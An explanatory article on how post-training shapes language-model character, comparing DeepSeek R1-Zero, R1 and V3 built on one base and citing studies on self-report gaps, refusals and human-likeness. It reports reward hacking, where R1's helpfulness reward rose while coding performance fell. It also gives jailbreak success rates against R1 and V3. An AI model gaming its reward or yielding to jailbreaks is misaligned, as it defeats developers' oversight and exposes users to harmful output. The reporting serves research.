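# What post-training does to a model's character: comparing models built on the same base

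## How a shared base lets us separate the effects of later training

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train the network on a very large collection of text. This produces a *base model*, which will continue any passage but does not act as an assistant. They then apply *post-training*, all the training that turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. After post-training, the model answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a recognisable manner.

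Pretraining usually costs far more than post-training, so developers often build several models on one base. *Sibling models* are models post-trained separately from the same base weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Siblings start with the same knowledge and habits, so a difference in their character should come from the later training. Researchers use this reasoning to find out where a model's manner, values and refusals come from. It works only if the base really is the same and the difference is too large to be an accident of one training run.

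### From base model to assistant

Few developers describe every stage of training, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The team also released the data and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Their *pretraining* collection held 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. *Mid-training* then used 100 billion tokens of selected material, with a heavy share of mathematics, code and question answering. Next, the models trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on their size, to learn to handle long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, compared with about nine days for post-training.

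The boundary between training phases is not sharp. The Olmo team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data, so their base model was trained on assistant-like text before post-training began. This doesn't undermine comparisons between models built on that base, because they all share the same mid-training. But it does mean that a trait found in a base model may not come from ordinary web text.

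Post-training commonly has three steps. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. In *preference optimization*, it learns to favour responses that people or other models have judged better. The training signal may come from a reward model (a second network that predicts such judgments) or directly from pairs of better and worse answers, as in the widely used direct preference optimization (DPO). In *reasoning RL*, the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

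The Olmo team trained three variants from the same base. Think and Instruct both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but Think was trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, while Instruct's data encouraged short, direct replies. RL-Zero went straight from the base to reinforcement learning.

The influential superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns what it knows in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and style. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested a version of this hypothesis on six base models and their post-trained descendants by comparing the models' answers with what a simple classifier could read from their internal states. The classifier could tell almost perfectly in every model whether negated statements were true, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training repaired their answers. Post-training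 made answers worse on average when the models had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Post-training therefore changed how the models used information they already held, and a model's character is largely a matter of how it uses that information.

### What character is and how researchers measure it

A model's *character* is its set of stable tendencies in manner, expressed values, refusals and self-description across many prompts. Interconnects' *Character training*, an essay on industry post-training, uses the word more narrowly, for traits in the manner of a response rather than its content. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between manner and content with a user who asks where to buy steroids. Sarcastic, protective and poetic versions of one model all declined to help, each in its own tone. Counting refusals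 would not distinguish these versions, which is one reason to use several kinds of measurement.

**Questionnaires** are the easiest way to make the comparison. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used two psychological questionnaires to compare six base models with their post-trained counterparts. It tested each item three times under every combination of three system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and three temperatures (settings for randomness in word choice), for 27 outputs per item. The post-trained models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Their scores also varied 40 percent less on the five standard personality traits.

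Free responses judged by another model come closer to ordinary use. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into about 2,300 requests for advice, each with two opposed courses of action. The 25 models they tested replied in their own words, and another model matched each reply to one of the two courses. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Every human annotator preferred waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking at once. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote requests in which two values conflict. A judge model graded each answer on a finer scale, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it).

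**Forced choices between traits** show a model's manner. Maiya and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of two traits, such as *pedantic* or *supportive*, without saying which it had chosen. A judge model then read the answer and identified the trait. The researchers used some 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits to rate each trait, much as chess players are rated from match results.

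Measuring refusal rates requires a set of requests and a rule for labelling the answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four assistants and had a judge model label each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The share of refusals ranged from 78.5 percent for Gemma 3 12B to 92.5 percent for Qwen 3 8B.

### Why a self-description can disagree with behaviour

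Models' scores on personality questionnaires poorly predict how they behave. Han and colleagues compared the scores of twelve post-trained models with their performance in tasks on risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy (undue agreement with the user). Only about 24 percent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent matched the direction found in human studies, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar gap for impulsiveness. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale, but in scenarios where people disagreed about what to do, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

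In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters and a judge model agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. Unreliable measures of behaviour therefore do not explain the gap between the models' self-reports and their behaviour. The raters could see which models were more guarded, but the models' own scores correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings of guardedness.

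More likely, a self-description draws on general text about AI assistants. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own rates of behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but was just as high, at 0.28, when they were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Asking models about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering. Two models built on the same base could therefore describe themselves in the same words but behave differently.

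A model's description of itself does sometimes predict its behavior. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked models about specific intentions, such as turning over cards cautiously in a particular game, instead of broad traits. When the question and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behavior averaged 0.40 across three tasks, about the level found in people. In separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias. Separate conversations are the better test, because in a shared one the model's earlier answer stays in its prompt and can influence what it does next. Self-description is still part of a model's character, and post-training clearly changes it, but it isn't a substitute for measuring the other parts.

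### The logic of the comparison

Any measured trait depends on at least four things. These are the base *b*; the *recipe* *r*, meaning the data, algorithm and settings of post-training; the *seed* *s*, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the order of the data; and the test conditions *c*. If *T*(*b*, *r*, *s*, *c*) is the resulting score, then the effect of replacing recipe 2 with recipe 1 is

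average over *s* of *T*(*b*, *r*₁, *s*, *c*) − average over *s* of *T*(*b*, *r*₂, *s*, *c*).

Both terms of the comparison use the same base and test conditions, and averaging over runs reduces the effect of chance. The result is still specific to that base and those conditions, since the same training recipe may have a different effect on another base.

Test conditions can change a model's score as much as training does. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, trained a small Llama model to prefer answers guided by feeling over those guided by logic. In a gambling task, the model then chose the less familiar of two machines 31.3 percent of the time. A short instruction to decide logically raised the figure to 66.3 percent, with no further training. If two models built on the same base are tested under different system prompts, a gap of that size could come entirely from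 the prompts rather than from their later training.

A test that leaves out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, may miss part of the effect of chat training. Laubrock cites evidence that much of what this training adds is found at those markers.

Labels also vary with sampling. Larsen repeated every request at four temperatures, with five sampling seeds each (these control the random choice of words during a test, not a training run). Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests received different labels across the twenty settings. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 98.7 percent of the time at temperature zero and 90.3 percent at temperature one. The share of requests that changed label for this model also depended on the judge, at 32 percent under one and 27.3 percent under another. Much of this noise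 averages out in a rate over hundreds of requests, but not in a handful of striking screenshots.

In an invented example, siblings A and B receive the same 500 borderline requests. With their makers' system prompts, A refuses 42 percent and B refuses 30 percent, a gap of 12 points. With no system prompt, A refuses 38 percent and B still refuses 30. The gap shrinks to 8 points, so a third of it came from the prompts. The developers then train two more models with each recipe, using new seeds.

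| Invented refusal rates (%) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 38 | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| Recipe B | 30 | 35 | 31 | 32 |

The average gap is now 3 points. Runs of a single recipe differ by as much as 5 points, and the spread between runs gives the gap a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the recipe may have no effect. If recipe B had produced 20, 25 and 21 percent, the gap would be 13 points, six times its standard error, and the recipe would be the obvious explanation. Testing the original pair on thousands more requests could not show whether the recipe matters, because one run of each recipe doesn't show how much runs vary.

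### Natural and controlled experiments

When a company releases two versions of a model, outsiders get a *natural experiment*, in which they observe a difference that somebody else produced, usually by changing many things at once. In February 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Interconnects described the new version as far more cheerful, with more emojis and frequent references to past chats, and complained that OpenAI had left the change almost entirely undocumented. Users could see that the character had changed, but couldn't tell whether the cause was new examples, new preference data or something else.

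Comparisons between companies explain even less, because the companies' base models differ along with their training recipes. Zhang and colleagues found real differences in character. Claude models gave priority to ethical responsibility and Gemini models to emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) avoids closed models in its main tests because they come without a base model for comparison, so nobody can separate the effect of being post-trained from the effect of being that particular model. It uses three open sequences of models, each including the base, the SFT model, the preference-optimized model and the final release. Such sequences narrow a difference down to one stage, although each stage still changes many things.

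In a *controlled experiment*, researchers change one thing themselves. Liu and colleagues took 12,159 pairs of responses, one guided by logic and one by feeling. They trained one copy of a model to prefer the logical response in each pair and another to prefer the feeling-guided response, using the same settings and seed. The copies then judged indirect replies to yes-or-no questions. The logic-trained copy of Llama 3.2 3B called 2.7 percent of the replies unclear, compared with 72.4 percent for the feeling-trained copy. Because the experiment used only one seed, we can't compare this gap with the variation between runs, but it is very large and ran in the same direction in all four models tested.

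The same method can isolate the effect of the base. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning runs that used the same problems, seed and problem order but started from different checkpoints. The run that started from a checkpoint with extra mid-training made formatting errors about a tenth as often as the other run.

Many experiments start from a finished assistant instead of a base model. The original is then the *parent* and the retrained version its *child*. Maiya and colleagues worked this way, as did Liu and colleagues, whose "Base" is an assistant that had already been post-trained. Comparing parent and child shows what the extra training added, but not where the parent's own character came from. Comparing siblings can miss traits that post-training produced. If both recipes teach politeness, the siblings will be equally polite, and only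 a test of the base model itself can show that the trait came from post-training.

### Three conditions for a sound comparison

This comparison requires models that share the same base, which similar names don't guarantee. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation in language models, follows seven lineages, each a sequence of checkpoints from base to assistant. In the InternLM2 family, the SFT model was trained from InternLM2-Base, according to its documentation. The release called internlm2-7b looks like the base from its name, but it had received additional pretraining. Companies do not always disclose enough to check which base a model was trained from.

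To tell which part of later training produced a trait, we need to know every difference between the models' training recipes. If we know only some of them, the comparison can still show that later training produced the trait, but not which ingredient did. The recipe also includes how developers chose which model to release. The Olmo team tried four learning rates for SFT on their larger model and chose among the results, so a released model may be the best of several attempts.

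A difference between two models can be attributed to their post-training recipes only if it is larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same recipe. Companies seldom release several runs of one recipe, so outsiders must usually estimate this variation from experiments on other, often smaller, models. A rough estimate can be enough when the gap is very large, but interpreting a gap of a few points requires repeated runs of the models in question.

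## DeepSeek R1-Zero, R1 and V3: three models from one base

In 2024 and early 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built three models on the same base, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The base has 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. V3 is a chat assistant. R1-Zero is a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning and no example responses. R1 is a reasoning model meant for general use. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents the shared base and gives test scores for three checkpoints along the way to R1, so we can compare the finished models and also see what changed between stages of R1's training.

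DeepSeek has newer models. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus as a hybrid that works with or without a thinking phase, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers a later generation. A hybrid uses the same weights for chat and reasoning, so it can't replace a comparison of separate models.

### Three recipes

R1-Zero had only reasoning RL. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored each one. An answer earned a reward for being correct and another, with equal weight, for placing its reasoning between the required tags. In mathematics the program compared the final answer with a reference, and in programming it ran tests. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then turned each answer's reward *r* into an *advantage*:

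advantage = (*r* − average reward of the 16 answers) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. If a correct answer scores one point more than a wrong one, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The same advantage applies to every word in an answer, so a writing habit spreads if it tends to appear in correct answers. The reward doesn't penalize text that is hard to read.

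DeepSeek ran this training for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. A small penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself. But DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to preserve the base model's way of writing. The company left out human examples because it suspected they would limit the kinds of reasoning the model could find.

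The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a more conventional training process for V3. An older chat model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the supervised fine-tuning responses for writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them. Reinforcement learning followed, using rules to score answers that a program can check and a reward model to score responses to requests such as creative writing. For open-ended questions, V3's own votes on the quality of answers were also part of its training signal.

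R1 went through four stages:

1. A *cold start*, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned the base on thousands of worked solutions. Most of the work went into rewriting R1-Zero's reasoning so that it read more naturally.
2. Reasoning RL, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 samples. Some 600,000 were reasoning samples, mainly correct solutions from the model that came out of stage 2. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and the model's own identity.
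4. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Only the last 400 steps included general requests, scored by one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

DeepSeek calls the intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The SFT in stage 3 started again from the base, as Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) also point out in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, so the stages don't form a single line of descent.

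| Model | Starting weights | Training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reasoning RL |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on rewritten reasoning |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reasoning RL with language reward |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 samples |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL, with preference rewards in the last 400 steps |
| V3 | V3-Base | SFT, then RL with rules and reward models |

R1 thus contains none of the weight changes that produced R1-Zero, Dev1 or Dev2. Any influence those models had on R1 came through training it on text they generated.

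### What each stage changed

DeepSeek ran the same tests on every checkpoint.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |
| ArenaHard (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 85.5 |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 39.2 |
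| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 | 1134 |

IF-Eval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as a request to summarise a text in XML in fewer than four sentences, so it rewards close attention to the form of an answer. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, a GPT-4 model picks the better of two answers, one from the model being tested and one from a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval also corrects for length, because judges tend to favour long answers. Both scores reflect manner as well as skill, since the judge may choose an answer for its clear layout, its tone or its accuracy. AIME is an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a number, so manner doesn't affect the score. Codeforces is a site for programming contests, and its rating depends on whether the code works.

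Dev1, trained on a few thousand examples, scored about 25 points higher than R1-Zero on both IF-Eval and AlpacaEval and 19 points lower on AIME. It was much better at presenting answers but worse at solving problems. DeepSeek calls the lower AIME score a partial degradation, but Dev1 started from the base model and never had R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of training. R1-Zero scored 15.6 percent on AIME at the start of its training, so the cold start probably improved the base model's mathematics too.

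Part of the gap in AlpacaEval may come from how the responses ended, since the judge received only the final part, after the thinking. On reasoning problems, R1-Zero's final part contained just the answer, whereas the cold-start examples ended with a clear, formatted solution. Writing up a solution for the reader is part of a model's manner, but a narrower part than warmth or tone.

Dev2 was trained from Dev1, so comparing them isolates the effect of reasoning RL with the language reward. This stage mostly improved skill. AIME rose by 15 points and AlpacaEval by 5.7, while IF-Eval barely moved and ArenaHard fell by 3.8.

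Dev3 gained about 6 points on both IF-Eval and AlpacaEval. DeepSeek attributes the AlpacaEval gain to the general samples in stage 3, which included writing and conversation. The general samples made up 22 percent of the samples but only about 6 percent of the tokens, because reasoning about mathematics and code is longer.

The last stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, but AIME by only 1.7. The preference rewards are the obvious explanation, but DeepSeek gives no scores from just before they were introduced, so the stage's first 1,300 steps may also have contributed. Those steps seem to have had some effect, because the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in this stage, more than in any other.

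To create training data for the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers using ArenaHard's own prompt format, and kept 66,000 pairs on which V3 had a clear preference. The last stage therefore trained R1 to satisfy criteria much like those in the ArenaHard test. The large gain on AlpacaEval suggests that the improvement isn't limited to one set of judging instructions, but language models judge both tests. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, R1 shared first place in late January 2025 in a ranking that adjusts for style. That ranking covers only the finished model, so it can't show which training stage voters were responding to.

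DeepSeek limited preference training to 400 steps because longer training led to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what the developers want. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek's choice of when to stop therefore partly determined how much the preference rewards shaped R1's manner.

The cold start and the final stage changed the model's manner the most, while the reasoning RL between them changed its skill. DeepSeek reports only one run of each stage, so the changes of 3 to 6 points are less reliable than those of 15 or 25.

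V3-Base scored 58.6 percent on IF-Eval, 12 points above R1-Zero. If DeepSeek tested the two in the same way, reasoning RL alone made the model worse at following instructions about the form of its answers. V3's conventional training raised the base model's score by 27.5 points.

### How R1 got its voice

**Language.** R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in a single piece of reasoning. To prevent this in R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

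language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

The language reward is the proportion of words in the target language, so 900 out of 1,000 gives a reward of 0.9. DeepSeek added this number directly to the other rewards. GRPO compares answers only within their group, so even a small difference in the language reward can have a large effect when the other rewards are equal. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct and well formatted, but eight are entirely in the target language and eight are only 90 percent in it. The first eight then have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. On questions the model can already solve, the language reward can therefore become the main influence on training.

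DeepSeek tested the reward by training a smaller model with and without it. The model was a version of Qwen, built by another company, that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning from R1. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores held up and coding scores fell slightly. The experiment shows that the reward works, but not how large its effect was on V3-Base.

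**"I" and "we".** R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". This difference was deliberate. DeepSeek thought users would find reasoning more engaging if it resembled a person's own train of thought, so it rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning for the cold start in several steps:

- It collected several attempts at each problem and kept those with correct answers and a readable format.
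- Human annotators turned some of the reasoning into a more natural, conversational style.
- A language model used those as examples to rewrite more of it, and people checked the results.
- V3 polished the reasoning and the solutions, and translated any reasoning that wasn't in the language of the question.

DeepSeek warns that this style, in which R1 writes things like "Hmm, okay, let me break this down", may lead users to trust the model too much. People chose the style, and DeepSeek writes that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and is not a sign of humanlike intelligence.

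**Thinking about the user.** V3 wrote the reasoning for some of the general requests in the 800,000 samples used to train R1. DeepSeek's style rules called for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting such as markdown. Above all, the reasoning had to begin with the user's situation and needs, including needs the user had not stated. In one published sample, a user wants a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The reasoning opens with the need to help the user, then discusses a possible underwater setting and how to build up to the surprise. Simple messages such as "hello" had no reasoning. These training examples are a documented source of R1's habit of considering what a user really wants, though the later preference rewards may have added to it.

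R1-Zero's best-known habit is interrupting itself with "wait" to check an earlier step. DeepSeek says this habit emerged during reinforcement learning. It counted ten words associated with second thoughts, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked repeatedly after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, which gave the model more room for second thoughts.

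However, V3-Base could already write this way. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave it 500 mathematics problems using R1-Zero's prompt. Some of its answers contained "Aha" and "wait", and one included "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking." Both findings can be true if the base model rarely used "wait" and training made it frequent.

Evidence from other models supports that account. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 cases where developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 cases the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. Olmo 3's base already used it about five times per 1,000 tokens, and the released RL-Zero training raised that to about 12. The training recipe also matters, because the researchers' own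 version of GRPO did not multiply the word's use on the same base. These models had at most 32 billion weights, so the pattern may not hold exactly for V3-Base.

R1 could have picked up the habit of using "wait" from fine-tuning on written-out reasoning alone. Kou and colleagues found that 13 of 14 models started using the word after such fine-tuning, although their base models had not.

Self-checking is not a reliable sign of better thinking. Liu, Chen and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero answers per question and compared those that contained self-checking with those that did not. For nearly half the questions, the self-checking answers were no more accurate.

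R1-Zero's correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, eight times as long as the base model's, and its wrong answers averaged 8,206. Longer reasoning can help with hard problems, but Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the training algorithm, GRPO, also has a bias towards length. The version they analysed divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per word than a short one. When they removed this division in experiments on smaller models, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer. The length of R1-Zero's answers may therefore be partly a side effect of the algorithm.

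### Refusals and values

R1 is less cautious than V3. DeepSeek gave both models 1,120 questions on discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, half in Chinese and half in English, and used a GPT-4o model to judge the answers. DeepSeek then combined such questions with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The company's public service has a filter that flags risky conversations by keyword and sends them to V3 for review, so DeepSeek reported results with and without the filter.

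| Share of answers (%) | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, direct questions | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| Unsafe, direct questions | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| Unsafe, direct questions, with filter | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Unsafe, jailbreaks | 36.4 | 85.9 |
| Unsafe, jailbreaks, with filter | 2.3 | 4.3 |

Without the filter, jailbreaks produced unsafe answers from R1 more than twice as often as from V3. The filter narrowed the gap to two percentage points, so tests of the two models through the public service largely measure the filter.

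R1's extra risk varied. R1 and V3 gave unsafe answers to questions about discrimination at almost the same rate, about 20 percent, but on questions about harmful behaviour R1's rate was 32.5 percent and V3's was 17.5 percent. When DeepSeek extended the test to 50 languages, using a score that gives partial credit for refusals, the models scored almost the same, with V3 at 75.3 percent and R1 at 74.2 percent.

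Some of R1's risk comes from showing its reasoning. Without the filter, V3 scored 67 percent for safety on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and R1 scored 35. R1 scored 58 when the judge read only its final answer, so the visible reasoning accounted for about 23 points of the 32-point gap. DeepSeek attributes much of R1's poor HarmBench result to requests involving copyright, because R1 would write out song lyrics when asked.

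In independent tests, Marjanović and colleagues also found R1 more likely than V3 to produce harmful content. The cause is hard to identify. R1 did receive safety training, as its last stage included a safety reward based on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Reasoning RL may have weakened the model's caution, but DeepSeek's safety comparison leaves out R1-Zero and the intermediate checkpoints, which could have shown at which stage the change occurred.

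On Chinese politics, however, R1 censors its answers more than V3. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1. V3 also censored its answers, but significantly less often. Some of its answers praised China without addressing the question, and most of its outright refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. Because the prompts were gathered with R1 in mind, the test was likely to make R1 look more censored than V3. Even so, a single refusal rate would hide how the models differ by topic, since R1 refused fewer questions about crime and harm. Perplexity, an AI search company, later retrained R1 to answer the censored questions.

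Marjanović and colleagues found initial evidence that R1 reasons longer about moral and cultural questions in English than in Chinese, and that its answers reflect different cultural values in the two languages. The language-consistency reward pushes R1 to reason in one language where R1-Zero might have used two, so it may affect the values R1 expresses as well as its readability. Giving R1-Zero the same moral questions would test this.

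### Why R1 and V3 are not independent

DeepSeek used R1 and V3 to help train each other, so they share more than a base. To train R1, DeepSeek used V3 to polish the cold-start data, check some of the answers among the 800,000 samples, write reasoning for general requests and generate the preferences used for the helpfulness reward. It also reused part of V3's SFT data, including examples about what the model is, a category DeepSeek calls self-cognition.

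R1 also influenced V3. To make V3's training data for mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek began with answers from an internal version of R1, which were accurate but long and poorly formatted. It then trained specialist models to combine R1's checking and reflection with a more concise style, and used their best answers to train V3. To measure the effect, DeepSeek tried similar data on the older V2.5 model. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2 percent, but the average answer grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens, so the model had picked up some of R1's style along with its skill.

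The differences between R1 and V3 must still come from post-training, but their similarities are harder to interpret. If both describe themselves the same way, the shared identity examples are a more likely cause than the base. Since each model learned partly from the other's output, the two probably differ less than models post-trained independently from the same base could.

R1-Zero is a better comparison for tracing a trait to the base because its training didn't use V3's examples or judgments. If V3 and R1 share a trait that R1-Zero lacks, their shared training material is a likely source. If all three have the trait, the base is a more likely source, although R1-Zero's prompt and rewards could have produced it separately.

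### Assistant text in the base

DeepSeek used no example responses in R1-Zero's post-training, but the base model's training data already included plenty of text written by AI assistants. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. It also says the mathematics and code in the training data exposed V3-Base to a large amount of worked reasoning.

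This material did not turn V3-Base into an assistant. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave several base models plain questions, with no surrounding prompt, and measured how often each one gave an answer instead of continuing the text. V3-Base had the lowest rate, while Qwen2.5 models answered every time. V3-Base answered more often when the researchers used R1-Zero's prompt, which introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant and explains that the assistant thinks before answering. The base model could evidently already produce such a conversation but needed a cue to do so.

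DeepSeek used that prompt throughout R1-Zero's training. Although R1-Zero wasn't trained on demonstrations of how to behave, the prompt gave it the role of an assistant, and its pretraining data included examples to imitate. If R1-Zero is polite or describes itself as an AI, it could have learned those traits from web pages full of chatbot answers rather than from reinforcement learning.

V3-Base was trained on text from July 2024 or earlier, so it can't have learned to second-guess itself from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was released that September. To rule out exposure to the output of reasoning models, DeepSeek also repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3 percent of AIME problems, compared with 7.9 percent for Qwen's own chat version. This is good evidence that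 reasoning skill can grow without examples from another reasoning model. The experiment doesn't show where R1-Zero's manner came from, because it measured only accuracy and the small model's pretraining may also have included chatbot answers.

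## Base, chat and reasoning versions compared across many model families

DeepSeek's chat and reasoning models differ in manner and caution, but one company's models can't show whether such differences are typical. Researchers have compared versions from several other developers, using psychology experiments, gambles, safety tests and attempts to talk a model out of its answer. Post-training changed the models in every family. The gap between chat and reasoning versions is less consistent, and depends on the training data and whether the model is thinking during the test.

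### Predicting what people do

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with versions trained to follow instructions, to reason or to process images. Its dataset, Psych-201, holds 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each participant's session is a plain-text transcript. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key for a real English word and another for an invented one. The transcript includes the instructions, every string and every key pressed.

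A model reads the transcript up to each response, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to what the person actually did. The score is the negative log-likelihood:

score = average of −ln(probability of the person's response)

Lower scores are better. A response counts as 0.22 in the average if the model gave it a probability of 80 percent, and as 3.00 if the model gave it 5 percent. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21 percent.

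Binz and colleagues compared each base model with its post-trained version using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average scores divided by their standard deviation. They calculated *d* for each experiment and averaged the results. The post-trained versions predicted people less well, by 0.11 for instruction training, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for vision training. These effects are small (psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect), but the base model did better in almost every pair.

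Overconfidence could produce such a result. If 80 percent of people choose an answer, a model that gives it a probability of 80 percent scores 0.50 on average. A model that gives it 95 percent scores 0.64, which is worse, even though both models rank that answer first. Binz and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy, which depends only on each model's top choice. The post-trained models were less accurate too, so overconfidence isn't the whole explanation.

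The gap has widened over time. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people. Newer post-training methods are a plausible cause, but each generation also changed the base model.

The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language, and that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts with correct answers. Post-training can also make a model better at predicting people. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on an earlier collection of experiments, outperformed its base by 0.28 on new tasks.

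Human-likeness in this sense isn't the same as character. Many of the experiments test memory, the perception of brightness or learning which option gives the highest reward. A model could be warm and honest with users and still be poor at predicting which words a person will remember. The score also measures how well a model predicts a person's choice, which may differ from the choice it would recommend. The moral dilemmas and economic games in Psych-201 come closer to testing values, but even there a good score means matching many people who disagree with one another. The study is good evidence that post-training moves models away from their bases in a similar way across families, but it doesn't show whether they become kinder, more cautious or more opinionated.

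### Attitudes to risk

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) measured risk tolerance, which is closer to a trait. They gave six models a 13-item questionnaire on financial risk, with questions such as whether to take $1,000 in cash or a 5 percent chance of $100,000. A score of 33 or more indicates high risk tolerance, and 18 or less indicates low. Some prompts were neutral, while others told the model to act as a bold or a cautious investor.

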